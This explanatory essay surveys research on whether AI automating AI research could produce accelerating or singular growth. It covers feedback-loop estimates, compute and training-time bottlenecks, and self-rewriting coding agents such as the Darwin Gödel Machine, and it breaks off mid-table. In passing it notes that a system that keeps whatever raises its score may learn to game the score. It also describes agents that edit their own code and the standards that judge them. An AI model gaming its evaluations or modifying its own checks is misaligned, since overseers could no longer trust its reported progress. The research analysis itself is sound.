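Cunningham and colleagues start with a small rise in algorithmic efficiency and trace every path by which it affects the speed of further improvement. They multiply the elasticities of the steps along each path and add up the results. If the total is above 1, progress accelerates by itself. This method doesn't require a formula for how people and AI work together.

In the basic model, AI methods affect the discovery of new methods in two ways. Existing methods directly make new ones easier or harder to find, and better methods also produce more capable AI, which does more research.

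Suppose a 1 per cent rise in efficiency directly raises the speed of improvement by 0.4 per cent. It also raises AI capability by 2 per cent, and each 1 per cent of capability adds 0.2 per cent to the speed, which contributes another 0.4 per cent. The speed therefore rises by 0.8 per cent in total. Because this is less than the 1 per cent rise in efficiency, efficiency keeps rising but its percentage growth rate falls. If each 1 per cent of capability added 0.4 per cent to the speed, the gain through capability would be 0.8 per cent and the total 1.2 per cent, so the percentage growth rate would rise.

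In the special case of Jones's equation with AI labour, the direct path contributes 1−β and the path through AI labour contributes λ, so the total exceeds 1 when λ exceeds β.

Improvements in AI also contribute to later ones by bringing in money. A better model earns more revenue or attracts more investment, which pays for more chips and data, which help to produce a still better model. These effects are slower, but they add to the total feedback.

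*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of this kind, in which several areas of research speed one another up and higher economic output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and only 5 per cent automation elsewhere led to singular growth within six years.

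### How close today's loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues used existing data to estimate the strength of the software loop alone. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities, and the product has to exceed 1:

- the return to research, which corresponds to r
- the extra research effort that comes from more capable AI
- the extra capability that comes from higher algorithmic efficiency

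They put the return to research at 1, assuming that efficiency triples each year and that research effort, counting staff and computing power together, also roughly triples. This simple method failed for Stockfish, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is reasonable here because algorithmic progress has been fairly steady.

For the third quantity, they compared models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with the computing power used to train them. They found that each doubling of computing power adds about 4.5 points. They assumed that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same number of points, since either change doubles effective compute.

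These two figures give the threshold. With a return to research of 1, the loop sustains itself if those 4.5 extra points are enough to double research effort. Each point must then add about 15 per cent to research effort (1 ÷ 6.5, compounded continuously). For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

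No one has measured this effect directly, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from two years of progress. In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet along with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time didn't clearly show that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, because 1.09 to the power of 16 is about 4.

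At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency would increase research effort by nearly half, but research effort would have to double for the loop to sustain itself. The feedback would therefore need to be a little under twice as strong.

The 9 per cent figure is probably too high for the period it covers. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Research also speeds up less than the staff do, because experiments need chips as well as people. In METR's *Notes*, a collection of informal research updates, Thomas Kwa uses the amount of code Anthropic's contributors merge to argue that its researchers' uplift from coding agents was plausibly more than twofold. A twofold uplift would mean about 4 per cent per point. If labour accounted for half of research effort, that would fall to about 2 per cent,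 and the loop would be about seven times too weak. Naam said the feedback needed to be five to ten times stronger, so modest changes in the assumptions are enough to reconcile the two estimates.

The threshold itself is also uncertain, because published estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely:

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
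| 2.5-fold a year | 0.8 | about 18% |
| 3-fold a year | 1.0 | about 15% |
| 10-fold a year | 2.1 | about 7% |

All three rows assume that research effort triples each year. The lowest figure covers only pre-training, while the highest, from a February 2026 article by Ho, covers the whole process of making a model. With Ho's figure, a gain of 9 per cent per point would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but 4 per cent would not. Research effort may now be growing by much more than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

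The software loop was therefore more likely than not below the threshold during this period, but the data don't exclude the opposite. The direction of change is clearer. Cunningham and colleagues expect each point to become more valuable, and note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. A model that can run an experiment overnight saves an AI researcher a day's work, which is much more help than a model that can only write a correct sentence.

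An average over 16 points would hide such a change. Suppose Anthropic's staff became 1.3 times as productive over the first eight points and four times as productive by the end of all 16. The average gain would still be 9 per cent per point, but productivity would have risen by about 3 per cent per point in the first half and about 15 per cent in the second. In this example the loop would already be close to the threshold. METR's later finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up fits a strengthening loop, but it doesn't prove self-sustaining acceleration, because the company's staff and computing power were also growing.

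Some evidence also suggests that extra AI labour brings sharply diminishing returns. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors' labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up, and their returns diminished much less. The curve for agents came from a single run, so it is weak evidence about AI research in general. But it suggests that estimates of r from human research may be too optimistic for AI researchers, since a million copies of one model may all find the same easy improvements and miss the same hard ones.

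### Narrow and broad capability

A single score for capability assumes that AI gets better at everything together. Cunningham and colleagues also consider what happens if it doesn't.

AI might speed up only some parts of making a model. Suppose training involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only the second. If AI cuts the second process to 5 units, the total falls from 100 units to 55, so training becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. Even if the second process needed no computing power at all, efficiency would only double. Progress could accelerate for a while and then stall until AI learned to improve the first process too. Cunningham and colleagues call such a period a growth spurt and think such spurts are likely.

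A more lasting gap could open between different abilities of the finished model. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps find better algorithms, from broad capability, which is useful across the economy. Only narrow capability has to improve for the loop to continue.

Suppose successive doublings of algorithmic efficiency take 6, 5, 4 and 3 months, but add 6, 4, 2 and 1 points to some measure of broad capability. Algorithmic progress is accelerating, but the monthly gain in broad capability falls from 1 point to 0.8, 0.5 and then about 0.3. Someone who looked only at research benchmarks would see an explosion under way, while most employers would see progress slowing.

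Cunningham and colleagues think near-term acceleration is more likely in narrow capabilities than in broad ones. They expect it mainly in software, games, mathematics and similar fields. This could happen because algorithms are much easier to test than, say, business strategies. A lack of data may also hold back broad skills, and more efficient training can't fully make up for it. AI's recent success in mathematics fits this pattern, as does the gap that Kapoor and colleagues found between checkable and open-ended tasks.

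An acceleration limited to fields with a clear test of success could still have serious consequences. Breaking into a computer system has such a test, so dangerous abilities like this one could improve quickly even if most useful ones didn't.

The division may not last either. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an AI built to do well on research benchmarks might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, or one that lets a model keep learning while people use it. Either would help most in fields where data are scarce. Broad capability could then catch up quickly after years of lagging.

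## Whether experiments, computing power and training time slow the loop

Jones's equation assumes that each gain in efficiency speeds up research immediately. In a laboratory, researchers may have to wait for chips to test a better training method, and the method helps only once someone has used it to train the next model. These delays could make progress gradual instead of sudden, or stop the loop from accelerating at all.

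### Faster than exponential but never infinite

Ord starts by asking how long a continuous process takes to reach infinity. If capability A improves at a speed f(A), each small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). The whole climb from a starting level A₀ therefore takes:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If A grows at a rate f(A), growth is singular when A reaches infinity in a finite time. For example, if f(A) is A², with A starting at 1 and time measured in years, A reaches infinity after one year. If f(A) is A, growth is exponential and A never reaches infinity.

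The equation dA/dt = A × log(A) lies between these two cases. If time is in years, A squares about every eight months. Starting from 2, it rises to 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and then about 4.3 billion within three and a half years. A eventually outgrows any exponential but remains finite on every date.

Ord thinks research could plausibly grow like this if AI researchers learned a little from one another, so that each one's output rose with the logarithm of their number. But it wouldn't grow this way if ideas got harder to find or researchers duplicated one another's work. If AI research were continuous, he would treat the possibility as only a minor point.

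### Why generation time matters

Feedback builds up in steps. If a microphone stands 30 metres from a loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach it, so the noise grows in steps of that length, which we rarely notice. In AI research a step can last months, because the loop isn't complete until the new model is doing research itself.

Suppose each generation takes two months and adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, and passes 10 trillion at the end of the year. The continuous equation with the same numbers reaches infinity after two months. The stepwise version never reaches infinity, because only six generations fit into a year and each adds a finite amount. The same is true of any loop with a fixed generation time, however large the gains become.

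Infinitely many generations can fit into a finite period only if they keep getting shorter. For example, generations of 6 months, 3 months, 6 weeks and so on add up to one year. Ord proves that growth is singular exactly when two conditions hold:

- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total.
- The gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up to more than any finite number.

If the first condition fails, only finitely many generations finish before any given date. If the second fails, A never passes some fixed level, even after infinitely many generations.

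Growth is singular only if A increases without limit and the generation times add up to a finite total. Easily meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. If the generations take 1 month, 1/2 a month, 1/3 of a month and so on, their total time has no limit, so growth isn't singular even if every generation multiplies A by 2^A. But if the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 months, which is only slightly shorter, and adds just 1/n to A, growth is singular. The generation times add up to about 101 months, while the additions to A have no limit, so A reaches infinity by then.

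The theorem is little help in judging which of these processes is more dangerous, because growth can be catastrophically fast without being singular, and singular growth can be slow for a long time. The first process soon produces numbers too large to write down, while the second gains only about 14 points in its first million generations.

### Solomonoff's example

In Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, AI provides all the labour needed to keep Moore's law going, and the first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months and the next three months. An endless series of doublings would take only four years in total (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …). A minimum time for each generation of hardware would prevent this, because the doublings could not keep getting shorter.

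Suppose instead that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips. Growth then settles at four doublings a year:

| Time since the start | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum | Speed at the original pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 years | 4 times | 4 times | 2.8 times |
| 4 years | infinite | 32 times | 4 times |
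| 5 years | – | 512 times | 5.7 times |
| 6 years | – | 8,192 times | 8 times |

The minimum makes no difference for more than three and a half years, and then it prevents growth from becoming infinite. Growth is still sixteenfold every year. Real chip factories are much slower than this.

In this example each generation brings exactly one doubling. If each brought more than the last, growth could keep accelerating despite the minimum, although it would never become singular. Ord finds it more plausible that each generation improves A by a roughly constant proportion. An explosion would then go through four phases:

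1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at human speed.
2. AI takes over more of the work and generations get shorter, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. Generations can't get any shorter, and growth is exponential again, now at machine speed.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Ord suggests that growth might stop well short of the limits of intelligence because of the training data, the use of neural networks or silicon chips, or some weakness in the AI that started the process. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude once AI has automated the research. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so that equals 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate.

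If efficiency doubled every month in the third phase, a gain of six orders of magnitude would take about 20 months, and a gain of sixteen would take about 53. Forethought gives roughly a 60 per cent chance that at least three years of progress would fit into one year, and a 20 per cent chance that at least ten years would. These figures come from a simulation whose inputs are mostly judgements, so they are mainly useful for showing how wide the range is.

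### More researchers with the same chips

Automation would give a laboratory far more researchers, but it wouldn't immediately provide more chips for their experiments. Suppose a laboratory has ten researchers and enough chips to test ten ideas a week. If every idea needs a test, a thousand researchers would still get only ten results a week. Economists call researchers and chips complements in this case. If careful thought can replace most of the tests, researchers and chips are substitutes, and the extra researchers help a great deal.

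The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures where a laboratory lies between these extremes. At zero, neither input can replace any of the other. Below 1 the inputs are complements, and above 1 they are substitutes. The table shows how much total research effort rises when labour increases and the chips stay the same, assuming labour and chips matter equally at the start.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
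|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

At any value below 1, adding researchers eventually stops helping, but the limit can be high. At 0.8, a laboratory could still multiply its research effort sixteenfold.

Some models of an intelligence explosion leave out shortages of computing power for experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, studies when AI labour can replace human labour but leaves these shortages to future research.

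In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If a company responds by buying so much more computing power that wages become a smaller share of its costs, computing power and labour look like substitutes.

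They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and obtained two incompatible answers:

- When they counted raw computing power, σ was 2.58, which makes labour and chips strong substitutes.
- When they counted experiments close in size to the largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The answers differ because models grew quickly. A unit of computing power became cheaper, but the price of an experiment on a model nearly as large as the latest one rose faster than wages. Companies kept paying for these experiments, which suggests that more staff couldn't replace the experiments.

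The data are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. A different ratio would not change the results if it stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. The assumption also puts the same training figures on both sides of the second calculation, so its close fit to the data is not strong evidence that the calculation is right.

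Cunningham and colleagues' checks mostly gave similar results. With only the DeepMind data, which has the most reliable wage figures, the two estimates were 2.30 and −0.01. But when they calculated the price of computing power differently, the first estimate fell to 0.89, below the critical value of 1. They call the findings inconclusive, which seems right.

Ho and Whitfill reach a more pessimistic result by assuming that σ is exactly 1. They estimate that about two-thirds of OpenAI's research budget went on computing power and a third on people. Under these assumptions, if computing power stayed fixed, research effort would grow with the cube root of the number of researchers. Doubling the number of researchers would raise research effort by only 26 per cent, and a thousandfold increase would raise it tenfold.

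They also estimate the returns ratio, r, from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. Its computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, and they estimate that algorithmic efficiency grew threefold a year. That makes r a little under 1 when staff and chips grow together. If the number of chips is fixed, only labour's one-third share of the research input counts, so r falls to about 0.3, well below the level needed for the loop to accelerate.

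Ho and Whitfill don't regard this as settled, because the result depends heavily on the assumed formula. They call for more experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets. If teams with a tenth of the chips found nearly as many useful improvements, a shortage of chips would be much less of an obstacle. They also want to test whether methods that work in small models also work in large ones. A full test would require training a frontier model, which very few organisations can afford.

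### Smaller, cheaper and better experiments

A laboratory short of chips could run smaller experiments. If researchers can predict how a method will work in a large model from a test a thousand times smaller, the same chips allow a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage doesn't change whether growth eventually explodes. To affect that, the advantage would have to keep growing, with each generation of AI able to learn from smaller tests than the last.

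AI researchers could also choose experiments better. Suppose one experiment in 20 now leads to a useful improvement. If better judgement raised that to one in five, the laboratory would make four times as many improvements with the same chips. Even if every experiment succeeded, the gain would be twentyfold at most, unless each success also yielded more. Better judgement could therefore make progress much faster for a while, but it wouldn't keep progress accelerating indefinitely.

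Better algorithms should also reduce the computing power that experiments need. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality, the same chips can test twice as many ideas on such models. They can also run twice as many AI researchers. Labour and experiments then grow together, so neither holds back the other, even if one is a poor substitute for the other (a low σ).

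This argument fails if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the newest models. A better algorithm increases what research chips and training chips can do by the same proportion, so a laboratory with a fixed number of chips still can't run more experiments at that scale. Much of the dispute over computing power therefore depends on how large useful experiments have to be.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models with older and newer methods and measured how much computing power each method saved. Most improvements saved about the same proportion at every scale they tested, and those improvements together accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

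The transformer was different because its advantage over the LSTM, an older network design that reads text in sequence, grew with scale. The LSTM needed about eight times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. When the researchers extrapolated to the computing budget that the trend among notable models implied for 2023, the ratio was about 350.

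Gundlach and colleagues could explain a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at that scale. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data accounted for 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For very small models, they estimate that algorithms might have improved only about 20-fold over the decade, less than the 32-fold gain Moore's law would have brought.

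Some of what looked like a steady flow of discoveries was therefore one old discovery becoming more valuable as training runs grew. A newer kind of transformer seems to become 63 per cent more efficient each year, as its computing budget grows, if it is compared with an LSTM. That yearly gain disappears if the baseline is an ordinary transformer, because the newer kind is twice as efficient at every budget.

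If growth in computing power produced much of the past gain, estimates of r based on that gain are probably too high for a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips. Small experiments may also miss the most important discoveries, because a method that works very well in a large model can look unremarkable in a small one.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier statistical study by Anson Ho and colleagues, found that improvements of this kind were negligible. The controlled experiments are better evidence on this point because the researchers could change one thing at a time. But their transformers had at most 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), so the figures for 2023 rely on a long extrapolation. They also leave out newer methods, such as training models to reason.

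Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of how this could stop progress. In it, capability equals training compute T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. With 100 units of compute, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further does nothing until the laboratory gets more chips.

They also suggest why the past might be misleading. Laboratories were buying more chips every year, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that work well at large scale. AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would have reason to look for algorithms that get more out of small training runs, as many academics already do. Nobody has shown how many such algorithms there are, but we can't rule them out from the historical record.

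### Waiting for the next model

Even a laboratory with plenty of chips for experiments has to train each new model. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note that Forethought describes as rough, examines how much this would slow a software explosion. In its simulations, the explosion takes about three times as long if a training run initially takes 100 days, and about twice as long if it initially takes 30. Unless the other assumptions are extreme, the explosion lasts more than ten months in the first case and more than seven in the second.

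Progress can still accelerate because a laboratory can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. Suppose each generation makes training four times as efficient. The laboratory could train the next model in half the time and still give it twice the effective compute. If the first run took 100 days, the next three would take 50, 25 and 12.5 days, for a total of 187.5 days instead of 400.

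Producing a new model will always take some time, because someone has to check that it works and some training steps have to happen in order. Fine-tuning and better scaffolds can bring improvements between full training runs, but Ord expects the fastest loops to stop producing gains soon if nothing else about the model changes. An agent can redesign its scaffold in seconds, but the scaffold is only a small part of what makes it a good researcher.

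### Data and chip supply

AI also needs data about the skills it is trying to learn. In *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, Tom Davidson says he expects laboratories to overcome the shortage of this data with money, since "the market economy will find a way". Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, replies that the shortage will definitely slow an intelligence explosion. He thinks AI has to learn how to do research from experience, including how to design experiments and coordinate many projects.

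Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the data used for pre-training from the exercises that models train on afterwards. Better filtering of existing text seems to improve models only once, but AI could help design new exercises with checkable answers. Data is therefore a weaker obstacle for programming than for work whose results take months to appear.

More chips would ease most of these problems, but getting them takes time. Ord estimates that developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades. Data centres also need electricity, money and permission to build. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 US projects in the first three months of 2026. Laboratories might eventually need more money, as a share of the economy, than investors are willing to provide.

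A laboratory could still make better use of its existing chips. In a software explosion that lasts less than a year, the supply of new chips would hardly matter until the laboratory had found most of the algorithms that work well on the chips it has.

### Which limits could prevent a jump

Whether a new model is a jump depends on how much progress the laboratory makes in one generation. Suppose AI suddenly makes the laboratory's research five times as fast. If a generation takes two months, each new model brings as much progress as ten months did before, so the first one is eight months ahead of the old trend. If a generation takes six months, each model brings two and a half years of progress at the old pace, and the first is two years ahead. Slow training delays the next model but makes it a bigger advance, so it offers little protection against a jump.

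A shortage of computing power for experiments is more likely to prevent a sudden leap, because it slows the research itself. If σ, which measures how easily extra researchers can substitute for computing power, is close to zero, a million AI researchers on the same chips would achieve little more than the present staff. But if σ is 0.8, research could approach 16 times its old pace, assuming that extra effort translates fully into speed. Three months would then bring up to four years of progress. Even a shortage of chips may therefore allow a large jump before it stops further acceleration.

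The other limits mainly determine how far AI capabilities rise. Missing data could leave a model excellent at mathematics but mediocre at management. A fixed stock of chips could stop progress once the laboratory had found the best algorithms for those chips. But a jump could also occur because an algorithm's performance can depend on scale. If a method looks ordinary in small tests but performs far better in a large model, the first large model to use it could be well above the trend, and researchers could not have predicted this from the small tests.

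Laboratories could reduce this uncertainty by reporting their generation times, especially for pre-training and for further training on tasks with checkable answers. Ord suggests that governments might require this. Laboratories could also report how much less a research team discovers when it has half the chips. This would show whether a sudden supply of AI researchers would speed up the work or just leave more of them waiting to run experiments.

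## What coding agents that rewrite themselves have achieved

An agent that edits only its own scaffold avoids most of these delays, because nobody has to train a new model between generations. Researchers can run dozens of generations in two weeks and check whether the gains compound.

Self-improvement compounds only if the gains grow as the agent improves. Suppose a coding agent makes 20 attempts to edit itself and its test score rises by 4 points. If its next 20 attempts add 6 points, it has probably become better at improving itself. If they add only 2, it is still improving, but more slowly.

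### From proofs to tests

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the strictest design for a self-rewriting program, which can change any part of its own code but only after proving mathematically that the change is useful. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

A Gödel machine starts with a program that solves problems and a second program that searches for proofs. The machine's axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, the known facts about its environment, and a utility function that scores its expected future success. The proof searcher looks for a change to the machine's code and a proof that making the change now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. If it finds both, the machine makes the change, which may replace the proof searcher too.

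This standard is demanding because a machine that leaves its code alone can keep searching for something better, so it must prove that rewriting now is better than continuing to search. Schmidhuber showed that any rewrite that passes is the best available, given the machine's axioms and resources, so the machine can't get stuck with a small improvement that prevents a larger one.

The Gödel machine's weakness is that many good changes can't be proved useful. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Even with unlimited computing power, the machine would have to ignore improvements it couldn't prove useful, and a real machine would also have to ignore those it couldn't prove in time. Schmidhuber answers that people can't do much either when no proof exists. But engineers constantly adopt changes that nobody has proved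 useful, because they can test them.

The only practical way to find out whether a change improves an agent built on a language model is to try it, because nobody can deduce from axioms how a network with billions of weights will respond. For example, giving a coding agent a new testing tool sounds helpful, but it may make the agent perform worse if its model learned to work differently.

Researchers therefore replaced the proof with a test. They change the agent, give it programming tasks, and count how many it solves. This is much easier, but it loses the guarantee. The result is noisy, it covers only the chosen tasks, and a search that follows the score can get stuck on a mediocre design. A system that keeps whatever raises its score may also learn to raise the score without getting better at programming.

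### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The best-known system of this kind comes from Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. It borrows from evolution by keeping a growing archive of agents instead of a single current version. The archive begins with one simple agent, which has a language model and two tools: one runs commands, and the other views files or overwrites them whole. The system then repeats five steps:

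1. It picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents attempt a further 140.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

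The choice of parent is random but favours agents that score well and have few offspring. If α is the share of tasks an agent solves and n is the number of its working offspring, its chance of selection is proportional to:

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent that solves half the tasks and has no offspring has a weight of 0.5. After nine working offspring, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as an agent that solves a fifth of the tasks and has no offspring. The system therefore concentrates on good agents but never abandons the weak ones, because their code may contain something useful.

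Zhang and colleagues ran 80 iterations, each producing one new agent. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that people have checked are solvable, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

The edits were the kind a human engineer might make. The agents learned to view selected lines of a file and to replace a piece of text without rewriting the whole file. They also began to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. Two of the changes that led to the final SWE-bench agent lowered the score at first, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

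These scores are now out of date. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026), a simple starting scaffold with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, solved 64 per cent of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks before it had made any changes to itself. The samples differ, but 80 rounds of self-editing seem to have achieved less than a better model did.

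### How much the self-editing contributed

A rising score doesn't show that the agents became better at improving themselves, because a fixed editor can also keep finding improvements. Zhang and colleagues tested this with three altered versions of the system. All the scores below come from the samples of tasks they used during the search:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
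| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, so each agent edits the latest version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The system always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The original agent, working as a fixed editor, raised the SWE-bench score by 19 points, but it made its gains early and then slowed down. Letting the edited agents make the later edits added another 11 points, so self-modification accounted for a little over a third of the 30-point gain.

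A second sign that the edited agents had become better editors is that their edits less often broke the ability to edit code. In the full system, 51 per cent of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the original agent made every edit.

The differences are probably too large to be noise, since three runs of the full system on Polyglot had a standard deviation of only 2.3 points. The comparison gives both versions the same number of edits, but the full system cost more than twice as much to run as the fixed-editor version, which cost about $10,000.

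The experiment is good evidence that an edited agent can be a better editor than the original. It isn't evidence of acceleration, which would require editing ability to improve by a larger amount with each generation. The system also couldn't change some important parts of the process: the language models, and the human-written rules for choosing parents and instructions for finding the next improvement.

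The edits also helped some models much more than others. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the scaffold that had evolved on SWE-bench, it scored 59.5 per cent, up from 19 per cent in the starting scaffold. But the scaffold that had evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini, an OpenAI model, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Polyglot score only from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent. Zhang and colleagues take such results as evidence of general improvement, but the second one suggests that some edits mainly make up for a particular model's weaknesses.

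### Other self-editing agents

STOP, from 2023, was an earlier attempt at the same idea. Researchers wrote a short program that used a language model to improve other programs, then ran this "improver" on its own code. Over successive rounds, the improver got better with GPT-4 but worse with the weaker GPT-3.5.

SICA (Self-Improving Coding Agent), from 2025, is a single agent that both solves the tasks and edits its own full code. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the best agent so far takes over as editor, with one sub-agent studying the archive to propose a change and another writing it. SICA's developers reported that its score rose from 17 to 53 per cent on a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks. The last row of the table above imitates SICA's rule of always building on the best version.

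The Huxley-Gödel Machine, also from 2025, instead judges an agent by how well its descendants perform, because an agent that codes well doesn't always produce descendants that do. If one agent scores 50 per cent but its descendants average 45, and another scores 40 but its descendants average 55, the second is the better one to keep modifying. Its developers proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to imitate Schmidhuber's original machine. In practice, the system can only estimate that value from the descendants it has already tested.

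Other systems make different parts editable. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers Gödel Agent, which alters its own program while running, and Live-SWE-Agent, which builds new tools during a task. The Red Queen Gödel Machine (2026) changes both the agents and the standards for judging them.

### Editing the editor

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that gets better at its tasks also gets better at editing itself. This holds only for programming, because the tasks and the self-editing are both coding. An agent that learned to write better poetry would not become better at editing itself.

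In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this assumption by putting the code that solves tasks and the code that edits agents into one program, all of which the agent can change. Their system improved about as much on Polyglot as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. Its accuracy at predicting which research papers a conference would accept also rose from zero to 71 per cent, and its score at designing rewards for training a simulated robot rose from 0.06 to 0.37.

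The starting agent scored zero only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so a fairer comparison is the existing human-built system for the paper task, which scored 63 per cent. When people rewrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's instructions by hand for each new task, it scored 59 per cent on the papers and 0.35 on the robot. The difference from the new system was not statistically significant. The self-editing agents had roughly matched what people could do by adjusting the editor by hand.

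Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also directly tested how well the editors could improve other agents. They took editors that had rewritten themselves while working on the paper and robot tasks, froze them, and gave each 50 attempts to build an agent for an unfamiliar job, which was to grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. An editor's gain was the difference between the best new agent's score and the starting agent's. The original editor's median gain was zero. Editors from the Darwin Gödel Machine also gained almost nothing, even though people had adapted that system to the earlier tasks. The editors that had rewritten themselves made large gains, apparently because they had learned general habits such as keeping a memory of past attempts and tracking performance.

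This is the most direct evidence so far that self-editing can produce a better improver. The starting agent for the grading task failed on format alone, so part of the gain may come from fixing that. More importantly, the experiment compares evolved editors only with the original one. To detect acceleration, researchers would have to run the same test on editors from successive generations, such as 10, 20 and 30, and find that the gaps between them were widening. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

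Researchers outside the group are more negative about the field. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) conclude that most self-improvement loops level off quickly and that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own ability to improve. These conclusions are compatible with the *Hyperagents* results because *Hyperagents* describes a laboratory experiment with a fixed budget of attempts.

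### Improving without test scores

Testing every new agent is expensive, and selecting agents by their scores may favor those that do well mainly on the test. In November 2026, Ren and colleagues therefore tried to avoid using test scores during self-improvement. Their method, ELITE, has an agent examine its own code and propose seven improvements. The method applies each one to a separate copy of the original agent, which gives seven working programs. The language model then reads their code, decides which changes fit together, and writes one new agent that combines them.

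For example, one program could read the full output of a command, another could detect whether the command had failed, and the combined agent could do both. Automatic checks reject any agent that won't run, but they don't measure how well it solves problems.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with two methods that choose agents by their scores on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark. The final agents then took the same 60 tasks, along with samples from two benchmarks that none of the methods had used. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the averages over three runs were:

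| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – |
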